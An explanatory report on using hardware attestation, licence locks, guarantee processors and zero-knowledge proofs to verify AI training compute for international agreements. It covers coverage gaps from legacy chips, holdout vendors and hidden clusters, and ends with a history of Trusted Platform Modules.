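# Verifying AI Compute in Hardware When Only Some Chips Take Part

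## How hardware attestation works and what partial adoption does to it

In hardware attestation, a computer chip signs a statement about its identity and the software it is running, and someone elsewhere can check that statement. Its usual uses are commercial. A company may use it to check that a laptop joining its network runs unaltered software, and a customer renting a computer in a distant data centre may use it as evidence that the machine is genuine.

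In recent years researchers have also proposed a political use for attestation. Developers train the most capable AI models on thousands of specialised processors, known as AI chips, running together for months. If those chips produced signed evidence of their work, a regulator or a rival state could check whether a developer was keeping to a rule, such as a cap on the computing that goes into one model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) uses two terms from computer security for the parties. The prover is the company or government whose computing is being checked, and the verifier is the party checking it. Such a scheme would start with millions of AI chips already in use, some too old to attest to anything. Some makers may decline to join, and researchers have often broken the security hardware the scheme would rely on.

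### Keys and certificates

Attestation relies on digital signatures. A device holds a private key, which stays secret, and a matching public key, which anyone may have. The device uses the private key to compute a signature for a message. Anyone with the public key can then confirm that the signature came from the matching private key and that nobody has altered the message since.

The factory burns a unique identity key into the silicon of each H100, an AI chip from the US company NVIDIA. According to Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a single security processor inside the chip can read this key, and the chip signs its reports with another key that it derives from the identities embedded in the silicon. For the later Blackwell chips, NVIDIA states that software, firmware (the low-level code that runs the chip's own components) and the surrounding computer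 never have access to the private key. This matters because the chip's owner may have a reason to steal the key.

A signature alone proves little, since anyone can generate a key pair. The maker therefore issues a certificate, a short signed document stating that a given public key belongs to a genuine chip. Makers split the signing across several levels. In NVIDIA's documentation for one of its network switches, a root authority certifies an intermediate authority at headquarters, which certifies an authority for each factory, which certifies the device. The H100 uses a chain of five certificates.

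The verifier works up this chain, checking each certificate's signature with the public key in the certificate above. The root authority signs its own certificate, so the verifier must have decided beforehand to accept that root and stored its public key as a "trust anchor". *RFC 9334*, a description of remote attestation by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, adopts the term from an earlier document. The Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body, published RFC 9334 in January 2023.

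The factory must be secure too. If staff generate a key on a separate machine and copy it into the chip, the key exists in readable form somewhere in the factory. If the chip generates its own key, only the public half has to leave the chip, but the factory must still make sure it certifies only keys from real chips. Birkholz and colleagues point out a regress, since any key that protects the factory's transfers needs protection itself.

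### Start-up and the root of trust

A verifier wants to know both the chip's identity and what software it is running. Evidence about the software accumulates as the chip starts up. A small program in read-only memory runs first and loads the next program, which loads the one after it, until the operating system is in place.

Two safeguards can apply to this sequence. Under secure boot, each program runs only if it carries a signature that the chip accepts. Under measured boot, each program takes a fingerprint, or measurement, of the next one before starting it. The fingerprint is a short number computed from the program's contents, so changing the program changes the number. No program can alter its own recorded fingerprint, so a corrupted program cannot replace it with the correct one. At the end, the chip holds a list of fingerprints covering everything it loaded.

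The verifier has to take the maker's word for the first program, because no earlier program ran that could take its fingerprint. It also has to take the maker's word for the secret key beside that program, but for nothing else in the sequence. The program and key together form the root of trust, on which every later security check in the device depends.

### One exchange, step by step

A single attestation then goes as follows.

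1. The verifier generates a random number that it has never used before, known as a nonce, and sends it to the chip.
2. The chip combines the nonce with its start-up measurements and signs the whole.
3. The prover's computer sends back the signed report with the chip's certificates.
4. The verifier climbs the certificates to a root it already accepts, and checks that none has expired and that the maker has not revoked any of them, meaning withdrawn its trust.
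5. Using the public key it has just confirmed, the verifier checks the signature on the report.
6. It compares the nonce in the report with the one it sent.
7. It compares the measurements with reference values, the known fingerprints of approved software.
8. It accepts or rejects the chip.

The verifier checks the certificates first because the signature check needs a public key, and only a valid certificate chain gives reason to believe that the key belongs to a real chip. *GPU Claims*, NVIDIA's list of the results its checking software returns, covers all these points and also includes whether secure boot was on and whether the chip's debugging facilities were off.

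Without a nonce, a prover could collect a clean report on Monday, load forbidden software on Tuesday, and send Monday's report to anyone who asked. The nonce prevents this because Monday's report cannot contain a number that the verifier generated on Tuesday. A timestamp would also work, but it needs a clock the verifier can trust, and many protected environments don't have one. The nonce shows only that the signature is recent. The chip may have taken the measurements hours or weeks earlier, when it started. NVIDIA's software uses a second nonce when it looks up a certificate's status, so that no one can replay an old "good" response after the maker has revoked the certificate.

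Passing attestation means that a genuine chip started with a particular set of programs. People still have to read the code to find out whether those programs enforce a rule. *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), from the Trusted Computing Group, the industry body that standardises such hardware, likewise says that a fingerprint acquires meaning once it is tied to something like an audit. A failed check is not conclusive either. The same essay warns that one faulty signal could lead to machines worth millions of dollars being condemned. It could also lead one state to falsely accuse a rival.

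### Authentic reports and missing ones

These steps all check whether a report is authentic. A verifier of AI rules also needs to know whether the reports cover everything.

Suppose a prover owns 100 AI chips, 70 of them send reports that can't be forged, and all 70 pass the verifier's checks. The verifier has learned a good deal about those 70 chips, but the other 30 may be unused, forecasting the weather, or training a prohibited model. The 70 reports would be the same in each case, so they give the verifier no reason to be more or less suspicious about the other 30. The verifier would still learn nothing about those 30 by using longer keys or checking the 70 more often.

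The verifier may not know that some chips are undeclared. If a prover has 100 chips but declares only 70, the verifier sees 70 out of 70. The true total has to come from another source, such as factory and sales records. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, therefore prefer tracking chips through the supply chain to relying on someone to detect a secret data centre.

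*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites figures from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owning company but had identified the buildings that house only about 15% of them. Epoch AI was looking for large sites and used public sources, so an intelligence agency may well do better. Small sites are harder to find, because a hundred H100s and their cooling fit in a 12-metre container that looks ordinary from outside.

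How much a gap in coverage matters depends on its size and on the rule being enforced. In *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, written for a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US organisation that has drafted an AI treaty, Gloria Z (2026) considered a data centre with 10,000 chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second. If 1% of that capacity escapes the reports, the hidden part performs 10^17 operations a second and takes 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days, to reach 10^24 operations, the draft treaty's limit for a training run. If 30% escapes, as in the example of 100 chips, the same run takes under four days. Higher coverage therefore slows a violation but does not rule it out. Real training falls short of a chip's rated speed, so both runs would take longer than these figures, but the ratio between them would be the same.

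Reports from a participating chip can be incomplete. Baker and colleagues describe chips that would sign a certificate for each piece of work, but note that the party being verified might delete an inconvenient certificate or never create it. Gloria Z raises a related worry about trusted execution environments, protected areas of a processor that shield code and data even from the machine's operator. The operator could attest to one such area and open a second for other work.

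The usual remedy is to account for the chips' time. In a 30-day month, 70 chips can supply 50,400 chip-hours, and if the verifier has confirmed 50,000 chip-hours of work, the remaining 400 are too few for a large violation. Scher and Thiergart want data centres to be able to make this argument. However, it does not cover the 21,600 chip-hours of the 30 chips left out of the accounts.

Baker and colleagues put a regime's chance of catching a violation at roughly that of its weakest part, because a prover who means to cheat will choose the easiest route. If checks on reporting chips would catch 99 cheats in 100 and the search for hidden clusters would catch 20 in 100, the whole regime would catch close to 20 in 100.

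Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar problem. For years, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) focused its safeguards on whether states' declarations of nuclear material were correct. In 1991 the agency uncovered a covert weapons programme in Iraq. According to a US Department of Energy timeline, the IAEA's board reaffirmed in 1995 that safeguards should verify that declarations are complete as well as correct. In May 1997 the board approved a model protocol, which the IAEA says came out of an effort to better detect clandestine activities.

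### Why a video service has an easier task

Most commercial users of attestation never have to count the devices that do not attest, because they hold something that the devices' owners want. A video service, for example, withholds the keys that decrypt its films from any television that cannot attest. It does not need to know how many such televisions exist or what their owners do with them, since every device that receives a film under this policy has attested first. In the scheme that Birkholz and colleagues set out, whoever relies on the attestation result treats a device as non-compliant until an acceptable result arrives. One of their examples is a bank whose systems refuse to transact with a computer not known to be in a good state. The Trusted Computing Group calls the power to grant or withhold something essential, because a verifier without it has no effect on security.

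A verifier of AI rules usually controls nothing that the prover needs. The prover already owns the chips, electricity, data and code, so it can train a model in an unmarked building without asking the verifier for anything. Some proposals would change this by using chips that slow down or stop unless they receive a periodic licence. The verifier could then withhold licences from chips with this lock, but other chips would keep working without one.

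### Legacy hardware, holdout vendors and a broken root of trust

Legacy hardware consists of devices that were made before a mechanism existed or can no longer receive its updates. According to NVIDIA, its chips have checked the authenticity of their firmware since the Volta generation, but they gained an on-chip root of trust and attested start-up only with Hopper, the generation of the H100. An update cannot add a key that was not put in the chip at the factory. The owner of an older chip can replace it or retrofit it with a separate verification device.

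A holdout vendor is a chipmaker that either does not build attestation into its chips or builds a version that the verifier does not accept. A verifier accepts makers one at a time by storing their root keys, which serve as its trust anchors. It may have good reason to leave a maker out, because whoever controls that maker's keys can certify anything. Baker and colleagues list China's Huawei among the designers that have built or announced confidential computing, the commercial use of trusted execution environments. A maker like Huawei could therefore have working attestation and still be a holdout to a foreign government. A Chinese verifier could likewise treat NVIDIA as a holdout.

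Chips that send no acceptable report are either legacy hardware or made by vendors that have not joined. If the root of trust is broken, the reports that do arrive are unreliable too. Anyone who obtains a chip's key, or the power to certify new keys, can in principle sign a valid report for software that is not running. Gloria Z notes that they could even do this without possessing the chip.

The standard response is revocation, in which the verifier stops trusting a key, device or piece of software it previously accepted. How many chips this affects depends on where in the chain the fault lies. Revoking one chip's certificate affects only that chip, while revoking a factory's certificate makes the verifier reject every chip certified under it, including those of honest owners. If the fault is in updatable software, the verifier removes the old version from its reference values, and chips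 can report again once their owners install the repaired version. Hardware faults usually can't be repaired this way. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

When a chip's certificate is revoked, a verifier of AI rules can no longer rely on the chip's reports, but the chip keeps its computing power. Suppose 70 of 100 chips report, and 40 of those share a certificate that the maker has to revoke. The verifier can then rely on reports from only 30 chips, while the 40 with the revoked certificate can still train models as fast as before. A video service, by contrast, ends its exposure by no longer sending films to the televisions it revokes.

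## Proposals for chips that attest to AI training runs

Attestation shows that a genuine chip started with approved software, but a rule about AI training concerns what the chip does over the following weeks or months. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed an early and unusually complete scheme for verifying this activity, and later designs borrow from it. Chinchilla is a language model that the AI company DeepMind described in 2022.

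### Snapshots, inspections and a declared transcript

Shavit assumes that the prover would gain from breaking a rule but will break it only if it can still appear compliant. The rule might cap the computation used to train a model, exclude certain training data, or require approval for models that score above a threshold on some test. To check compliance with any of these rules, the verifier needs a trustworthy record of the training.

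A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts in small steps. A large model's weights do not fit in one chip's memory, so each chip holds a portion called a shard. Shavit uses the shards as evidence.

1. At random moments the chip's firmware pauses the chip and copies its current shard to storage that the prover controls. A prover who knew the timing could swap in false weights beforehand.
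2. The firmware computes a hash of the copy, a short fingerprint like those in measured boot. It keeps the hash in memory that only the firmware can write to, or signs it and sends it to a server that the verifier trusts.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random, confirm their serial numbers, read the hashes and look for signs of tampering.
4. For each hash, the prover produces the matching shard and declares the training run that it came from.
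5. Prover and verifier test that declaration on a cluster of chips that both of them trust.

In Shavit's scheme, attestation is meant to show that the chip is running the logging firmware. Chipmakers would sign only firmware that logs, and chips would refuse older versions. Shavit does not rely on this alone, because the prover possesses the chips and can undermine a chip's security features given enough time with it. He argues that most physical attacks leave damage an inspector can find, so the scheme needs human inspectors as well as signatures. Provers who do not want inspectors in their data centres could send the selected servers to a neutral site.

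Inspectors need to find only one chip that took part in a forbidden run. Suppose a prover owns 100,000 H100s and continues a run for 10^25 operations beyond the legal limit. At the H100's rated 10^15 operations a second, this takes about 3,860 chips for 30 days, or 3.9% of the stock. If each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, 95% of those chips will hold at least one by the end. A randomly chosen chip then has about a 3.7% chance of containing evidence, and the chance that s inspections all find nothing is (1 − 0.037)^s. This drops below 10% at 62 inspections a month, or 744 a year, close to the 771 a year that Shavit's table gives for a slightly smaller run.

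Larger runs require far fewer inspections. For the same stock of 100,000 chips, Shavit estimates 60 inspections a year for a run of 1.27 × 10^26 operations and 24,300 for one the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Only snapshots taken after the run passed the limit count as evidence, because a prover who stopped earlier would have broken no rule. The guarantee therefore applies to runs of at least twice the limit, and a verifier has to set the working limit lower to catch smaller excesses.

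Several provers might each contribute a few chips to a shared run, so an international verifier would have to treat the world's chips as one stock. Shavit assumed 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and estimated about 232,000 inspections a year for a run of roughly 10^25 operations. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would take about 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. The number of inspectors rises in proportion to the stock, so if the 20.2 million chips in Epoch AI's count were as fast as he assumed, the same standard would take nearly 470.

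The verifier can learn little from a shard alone, because it doesn't show what training produced it. The prover must therefore keep a transcript of every run, containing the training data in order, the settings, and copies of the whole model saved at intervals (checkpoints). Repeating the entire run would take as much compute as the original, so the verifier repeats only randomly chosen segments. For each segment, it starts from one checkpoint, trains on the declared data up to the next checkpoint, and compares the two results. Because of small hardware differences, two honest runs never match exactly, so the verifier accepts a result within a small distance ε of the declared one.

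Jia and colleagues devised this test, called proof of learning, in 2021 for disputes over who had trained a model. Other researchers later produced false transcripts that passed it. Shavit's version has to be stronger because his prover knows the true transcript and might spend more on a forgery than on the training. He leaves a provably secure method to future research and suggests partial defences in the meantime. The verifier could keep some of its tests secret, as the IAEA does. The prover could also be required to commit to its data and settings before training starts, but this does not suit reinforcement learning, in which the model generates much of its own data during training.

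Because the transcript contains a company's most valuable secrets, the prover at first hands over only hashes of it. Later, the prover loads the transcript itself onto the trusted cluster, which is disconnected from outside networks, and the two sides confirm that it matches the hashes. They then re-run the chosen segments and test the model against the rules on that cluster, so that the verifier learns the results without seeing the data.

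Random sampling also requires a complete list of chips. Shavit proposes that governments monitor chip factories and track each chip to an owner, whose name would go into a directory. In 2023, fewer than two dozen factories could make chips at 14 nanometres or finer. Inspections would also test the directory, since an owner who has secretly resold a chip cannot show it to inspectors.

Shavit concedes that owners already had hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the necessary security features, and that governments might be unable to retrofit or even find them. His scheme cannot detect a training run small enough to be completed on those chips alone. He also deliberately exempts some chips, because AI chips do other work, such as climate modelling, and he knew of no straightforward way for firmware to distinguish that work from training. Until someone finds one, his guarantee covers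 only the chips that the prover lets the verifier monitor. In the example above, a prover with 4,000 exempt chips could complete the forbidden run on them without leaving a snapshot.

### Licences and locks

In Shavit's scheme, the chip keeps records and governments decide how to respond. Other designs would also let someone stop the chip. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, focuses mainly on enforcing US export controls in the near term, and on international agreements later.

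CNAS proposes that every high-performance data-centre chip contain a hardened security module. The module would block the chip from working unless its firmware and software were valid and up to date and, where the rules require one, the chip held a current operating licence. The manufacturer or a regulator would renew the licence periodically, and could withhold it from an owner who had obtained the chip illegally or refused a required check. Owners could also use a trusted execution environment to support claims about a training run, such as the amount of computation or the dataset used, without revealing the data.

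CNAS proposes building the system in stages. A firmware update could add early licences to exported chips. Tamper-evident chips would come next. They show when someone has interfered with them, so they would need occasional inspections. Tamper-proof chips, which resist interference or disable themselves, would reduce the need for inspections. CNAS estimates that leading firms would need 18 months to four years of technical work.

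CNAS argues that because the supply chain for the most advanced chips lies within a few allied countries, only those countries need to agree for every cutting-edge chip to carry the module. The plan would cover only future chips made within that supply chain, not older ones, and the argument holds only while no one outside those countries can make competitive chips. CNAS adds that governments would still need to track who owns the chips and, in some settings, inspect them.

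Kulp and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, described two narrower mechanisms in a working paper the same year. Ansari (2026) summarises both in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. The first is offline licensing, under which a chip drops to 1% of its normal performance when its licence expires. Intel already sells a product on a similar principle, where customers pay to unlock processor features. The second, called a fixed set, restricts communication between chips. Training a large model needs fast links between chips, so each chip would exchange data at full speed only with a group authorised in advance, and slowly with any other.

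Both mechanisms help a verifier by making hidden chips less useful, but neither records what the chips compute. If 30 undeclared chips all had the licence lock and received no licences, they would together do the work of 0.3 of a chip, compared with 30 without the lock.

The fixed set has another weakness, because developers are learning to train models over slow connections. Ansari cites start-ups that have trained models with up to 10 billion weights across continents at ordinary internet speeds, and considers limits built into the chip's own links speculative. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), which reports on an August 2024 workshop, suggests encrypting the links between chips. This could verify which chips take part in a run as well as limit their number. It adds that any such mechanism must suit many chip designs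 and network layouts.

Licensing also raises a political problem, since whoever issues the licences could shut down another country's data centres. To avoid this, Baker and colleagues suggest that a small, known group of the prover's own chips could approve the licences while the verifier monitored all communication with that group. The verifier would see each request but could not refuse it, so a prover could go on licensing its chips after the verifier had caught it cheating.

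### A guarantee processor beside each chip

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), written for the British research agency ARIA, proposes moving the checking from the AI chip to a second processor. This guarantee processor would sit between the AI chip and everything outside it, with access to all data and instructions going in and out. A tamper-proof enclosure would hold both processors and the AI chip's memory. If anyone tried to open it, a separate circuit would erase the secrets inside, including the key that signs reports, and could burn out fuses to disable the AI chip permanently.

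Guarantee processors could authenticate messages to one another and combine their records across a cluster. The owner could then prove that training a model took fewer than some number of operations, without disclosing the exact figure or any technical detail. The processor could also enforce rules, for example by halting a run that passed a threshold without certain safety tests. Either the owner alone or a group of states could set those rules. To keep the devices current, the processor could block its chip unless the owner installed a firmware update about every three months.

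The second processor is easier to trust than a whole AI chip because it can be small, standardised and open for anyone to examine. Rival states would still have to trust the factories that make it, and Petrie and colleagues want all relevant parties to be able to monitor that supply chain. They are confident that some version is feasible, but expect early versions to have weaker security and simpler rules.

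Petrie and colleagues also expect adoption to begin far short of full coverage. In their sketch, companies first buy stronger security to protect their models from theft, and governments then require it in certain export destinations. Later, perhaps after an alarming incident, major states extend the requirement to the data centres of leading AI developers and then to others, to rule out secret side projects. At that stage the verifier would have to watch every relevant chip factory and register every powerful chip. They accept that motivated actors will always find some computing power outside the system, and they think it can govern only the most computation-heavy work. States that make chips could also leave the system gradually by producing chips without the enclosure.

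Their simple game-theoretic model gives an idea of how much hidden capacity an agreement could survive. It suggests that states will keep to the agreement if detection is quick enough to hold a cheat's chance of winning the race to 75% or less, if they see at least a 10% chance of catastrophe without coordination, and if they value victory at not much more than 1.5 times the existing balance of power. A rough calculation that counts both defeat and catastrophe as zero gives a similar break-even point. Keeping the agreement is worth 1, and cheating is worth 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5, or about 1.01. If a large undeclared stock of chips raised the cheat's chance of winning to 90%, cheating would be worth about 1.2.

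### Workload certificates and the four subgoals

Baker and colleagues propose that the AI chips themselves issue signed "workload certificates", without a guarantee processor. One certificate might attest that a particular model came from particular code and data, and another that a given model produced a given text. A limited version already exists as open-source software.

The prover would first declare whether a job was training or use of a finished model, and where in memory the weights and data would be. The chip's system software, kept in place by secure boot, would check that declaration against what the code and data actually did. It could then test whether the model met the rules. Instead of running these checks itself, the software could sign a log for the verifier to examine later on a trusted cluster.

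To judge this and other designs, Baker and colleagues divide verification into four subgoals. The verifier must establish that:

- declared work is what the prover says it is;
- declared models, data and code have the properties that the rules require;
- known data centres do no large-scale work that the prover has not declared;
- no hidden clusters exist that are large enough to break the rules.

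Certificates could meet the first three. For declared work, the chip itself reports which code and data it used, so the verifier does not have to infer this from outside signs such as power consumption. Baker and colleagues regard this transparency as the main strength of on-chip methods. However, the prover may disguise its weights or data, and recognising them once disguised is still an unsolved problem. For the required properties, the certificate can identify the exact model that passed a test, but the test must still be a good one.

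Undeclared work in a known data centre is harder to rule out, because a prover could withhold a certificate. Baker and colleagues suggest several safeguards. Each chip could keep a protected count of the certificates it has issued, so that a missing one would leave a gap. The chip could also stay powered continuously with its certificates in memory, or stop working properly unless the verifier confirmed receiving them. Each certificate could state how many chip-hours the work took, so that the verifier could account for the chips' time.

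Even in a declared cluster, if only some chips keep records, data or instructions could pass through the others without leaving a trace. Baker and colleagues propose that each participating chip check that its neighbours are also running the required software, or that the cluster's main processor list every chip on the certificate. A data centre with both old and new chips would therefore have to separate them or accept incomplete certificates.

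Certificates cannot meet the fourth subgoal, because a hidden cluster issues none. Baker and colleagues' on-chip solution is a tamper-proof chip that will not run non-compliant work wherever it is. It would help only after the chip factories were part of the system and older clusters had been found through methods such as satellite images, intelligence or whistleblowers. The other designs have the same limit, so Shavit relies on the chip directory, CNAS on ownership tracking, and Petrie and colleagues on factory monitoring and a register.

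### How ready the mechanisms are

Ansari rates the readiness of 20 mechanisms for governing AI through hardware, some of which involve no special chips. The four levels are mechanisms that governments could deploy now, those that need engineering but no basic research, those that need research and development, and speculative ideas. Ansari then asks which mechanisms would suit domestic regulation, an agreement between two states, a multilateral treaty, and voluntary action by industry.

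Domestic regulators can already use many tools, including cloud companies' billing records, checks on customers' identities and rules on reporting large training runs. Ansari's treaty system has six core mechanisms. The last column of the table adds the chips that each could reach.

| Core mechanism for a treaty | Ansari's rating | Chips it could reach |
|---|---|---|
| Counting operations on the chip | Needs research and development | Chips with a secure counter |
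| Proof of training, as in Shavit's scheme | Needs research and development | Chips that log snapshots |
| Claims backed by a guarantee processor | Needs research and development | Chips inside the new enclosures |
| Off-switches in the hardware | Needs research and development | Chips with the switch |
| Physical inspection | Deployable now | Any chip at a known site |
| Controls on chipmaking equipment and factories | Partly deployable now | Future chips from factories under control |

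Ansari concludes that the mechanisms a treaty needs most are also the least mature. This is true of the four that depend on new features in or around the chip, but not of inspections and controls on chipmaking, which work whether or not a chip can attest to anything. A treaty in the next few years would therefore have to rely on the parts of these schemes that depend least on new hardware features.

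The ratings are one researcher's reading of published work and take the more cautious view where sources disagreed. Classified or commercial projects may be further along. Ansari also sets a less strict standard for security than some designers do, arguing that hardware need only make cheating expensive and leave traces, because a state can attack a few chips in a laboratory but not easily thousands. This fits Shavit's combination of signatures and inspectors. This approach does not protect against a state that corrupts chips at the factory, which Ansari considers the more serious danger.

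Ansari adds several years of rollout to CNAS's development estimate and concludes that the most important mechanisms would take six to eight years or more. Governments' power to demand them depends on a few companies making nearly all advanced chips, and Ansari suggests that this leverage could erode by about 2032 on a pessimistic view and 2036 on an optimistic one. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. Their timetable is shorter partly because one of their schemes does not depend on new AI chips. It combines narrow-purpose verification devices installed in data centres with a shared data centre that both sides have checked.

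### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposes verifying training with zero-knowledge proofs instead of special AI chips. A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic way to convince someone that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. A developer could use one to show that it trained a model as declared while keeping the model, its design and the data secret.

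Earlier researchers considered proofs of training impractical for large models. According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, Baker's group put the overhead at about 500,000 times the computation used for training. Existing proof systems also use exact arithmetic, while AI chips round their results at every step, so the proof covers a slightly different calculation from the one the chips performed. The new design encodes the chips' rounding rules and avoids repeating the training inside the proof system.

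Before training, the developer publishes a single hash that commits it to the model's design, its starting weights and its dataset. During training, the chips keep publishing hashes of intermediate results, and a separate device that the developer does not control records hashes of the traffic between servers. An auditor can then challenge any step. The developer reloads the weights from that step and repeats the calculation on its own chips. The proof system checks that the results match the published hashes and that a random sample of the individual calculations is correct. If 1% of the entries in a result were wrong, 4,605 random checks would all miss them with probability 0.99^4605, or about 10^-20.

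The developer could also commit to a limit on total computation. Each proof would add the operations of the latest step to a running total, and the developer could not produce a valid proof once the total exceeded the limit.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate the developer's extra cost at 2–10% for a run on the scale of Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion weights. That is $2–10 million on a $100 million budget. Most of the extra cost comes from making the chips round the same way every time, so that repeating a step gives an identical result. The researchers expect a deployable proof of concept in about 36 months, compared with six to ten years for custom verification chips.

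These are projections from small tests. The overhead figure for identical rounding comes from a test on a model with 7 billion weights using eight H100s, while Llama 3.1 405B needed 16,384. The schedule also depends on 13 open problems. The riskiest concerns backpropagation, which calculates how each training step should change the weights. No one has produced a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation for a model with even a million weights, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say they would have to redesign the protocol if that turned out to be infeasible.

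The design covers only the initial training of dense models, which use all their weights for every piece of text. It does not yet cover models that use only some of their weights at a time, reinforcement learning, or training across several data centres. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues acknowledge that such models and reinforcement learning are increasingly important to the most capable systems.

Since the AI chips need no secret key, the method could in principle work with legacy hardware and with chips from holdout vendors. But the cost estimates assume NVIDIA's software, and support for other chip designs is still an open problem. The auditor also needs a reason to trust the device that records the traffic. The auditor can install its own box, which requires access to the data centre. A network card that attests to its own firmware is easier to deploy, but the scheme then depends again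 on a root of trust, in the network card instead of the AI chip. Both versions observe only the clusters where someone has installed them.

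## Trusted Platform Modules in personal computers, 1999 to 2026

In 1999, an industry alliance began work on adding a root of trust to personal computers, which lacked one. In 2021, 22 years later, Microsoft made the resulting chip a requirement for Windows, the operating system on most PCs.

### A security chip for electronic commerce

On 11 October 1999 Compaq, Hewlett-Packard, IBM, Intel and Microsoft founded the Trusted Computing Platform Alliance. Metzger (1999), in *Trusted Computing Platform Alliance Invites Companies to Join*, forwarded their press release to a cryptography mailing list. The founders had electronic commerce in mind and quoted a forecast that online trade between businesses would grow from $43 billion in 1998 to $1.3 trillion in 2003. Companies that managed many PCs had no standard hardware functions for security, so the alliance proposed to define some for key storage,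 signatures and checks on the software that starts a computer. It promised that owners would keep complete control over the information on their machines.

The alliance drew suspicion early. Intel had recently faced protests over the unique serial number in its Pentium III processors, and Ross Anderson (2003) later argued in *'Trusted Computing' Frequently Asked Questions* that the company had helped set up the alliance to find safety in numbers. According to The Register's *Intel, MS, other names face fresh privacy row* (2000), the alliance had about 70 members by April 2000, and they had to sign non-disclosure agreements to learn more about its plans.

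IBM moved first and was already putting encryption chips into its NetVista desktops when the alliance issued version 1.0 of its specification. It expected large companies to be the first buyers (Redmond Channel Partner, *IBM Industry Group Unveil Secure Platform*, 2001). More than two years later, according to Tech Monitor, IBM was still the only company selling products that supported the specifications. In April 2003 the leading members formed the Trusted Computing Group to succeed the alliance. *Trusted Computing Group Forms* (Fisher, 2003) reported that the new group would adopt the existing specifications and had invited all 200 of the alliance's members to join. The specifications centre on the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip or firmware component that stores keys and signs records of the software the computer started.

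### How a TPM records a start-up

A PC may load dozens of programs as it starts, and a cheap chip has little room for their fingerprints. The TPM therefore folds them into one running hash, which it keeps in a platform configuration register. The register begins at zero when the computer powers up. Before each new program starts, the software already running sends the program's measurement to the TPM, which calculates

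new value = H(old value, measurement)

where H is a hash function. This operation is known as extending the register. Start-up software can extend the register, but has no command for setting it to a value of its choice.

A toy version of H shows the effect. It multiplies the old value by 7, adds the measurement, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 97. Suppose the boot loader, which loads the operating system, has the measurement 12 and the operating system has the measurement 30.

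1. The TPM extends the register with the boot loader: 7 × 0 + 12 = 12.
2. It extends the register with the operating system: 7 × 12 + 30 = 114, which leaves a remainder of 17.

The same two measurements in the opposite order give 30 and then 7 × 30 + 12 = 222, which leaves a remainder of 28. If someone alters the boot loader so that its measurement becomes 13, the final value in the original order is 24.

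The toy function would be useless in practice because the altered boot loader could report 23 for the operating system instead of 30, and the register would end at 17 again. With a real hash function such as SHA-256, which has 2^256 possible outputs, nobody knows a feasible way to find a false measurement that returns the register to its expected value.

To attest, the TPM signs the final value together with the verifier's nonce. The PC also sends an ordinary log of all the measurements, and the verifier recalculates the value from it. If the result matches the signed value, the log has no missing, altered or reordered entries, and the verifier can look up each program. This check does not cover anything the PC did not measure.

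The TPM can also "seal" a key, releasing it only when the register holds a particular value. If a thief starts a stolen laptop with a different operating system, the value differs and the disk stays encrypted. Sealing needs no certificate or outside party, so it is useful even if only one PC has the chip.

### Palladium and the owner as adversary

In 2002 Microsoft announced a more ambitious plan, which it called Palladium and later renamed the Next-Generation Secure Computing Base. The system would run selected programs in isolated memory, encrypt their keyboard input and screen output, seal data so that only particular software could read it, and support remote attestation. It needed a security chip and changes to the processor, chipset and graphics card.

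Anderson objected that the design would move control of a PC from its owner to whoever wrote its software. For example, a film studio could release a film only to PCs that attested they were running an approved player, and the player could then limit copying, charge for each viewing or refuse to run in some countries. He thought Microsoft had more to gain from office documents than from films. A law firm holding protected files from a thousand clients would need each client's permission to switch to a rival's software, which would let Microsoft raise its prices. The privacy group EPIC warned that Palladium could make Microsoft the gatekeeper for identification on PCs.

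Schoen (2003), in *Trusted Computing*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, made a narrower case. He accepted that all four features could improve security but objected to the form that attestation took. At the time, some banks' websites required Microsoft's browser, and customers got around this by setting other browsers to identify themselves as Microsoft's. Schoen argued that reliable attestation would end that freedom by letting websites refuse customers because of their software, for any reason. He objected that the design treated the computer's owner as one more attacker, and he wanted a change that would let the owner's wishes prevail, which he later called "owner override".

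David Safford of IBM Research answered the critics in *Clarifying Misinformation on TCPA* (2002), after testing his points on a PC with the alliance's chip, running both Windows and Linux. He wrote that the chip responds to requests and cannot control what the computer runs. It contains no list of approved programs or banned serial numbers, and the owner can turn it off. The specification also lets the owner use several identities, so that the chip's unique key need not identify the machine. Safford thought digital copy protection was "stupid", but he saw no more reason to condemn the chip because someone might use it for a bad application than to ban encryption because criminals use it.

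Safford and Anderson were partly arguing about different things. Safford defended only the chip and explicitly excluded Palladium, while Anderson wrote mostly about what companies could build once the chip was everywhere. Safford had the better evidence about the chip as IBM sold it. But his defence did not resolve Schoen's objection that outsiders could demand an attestation and refuse those who would not give one.

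Schoen's override would protect PC users from websites that try to dictate their software, but on AI chips it would also let a prover attest to software it was not running. Safford, defending the TPM, explained that the alliance designed the chip to protect the owner's data from outside attack and did not aim to make it resist physical attack by the owner. A regime for AI chips would need attestation that the owner cannot override, the feature Palladium's critics disliked most, in hardware much harder to tamper with than the early TPM.

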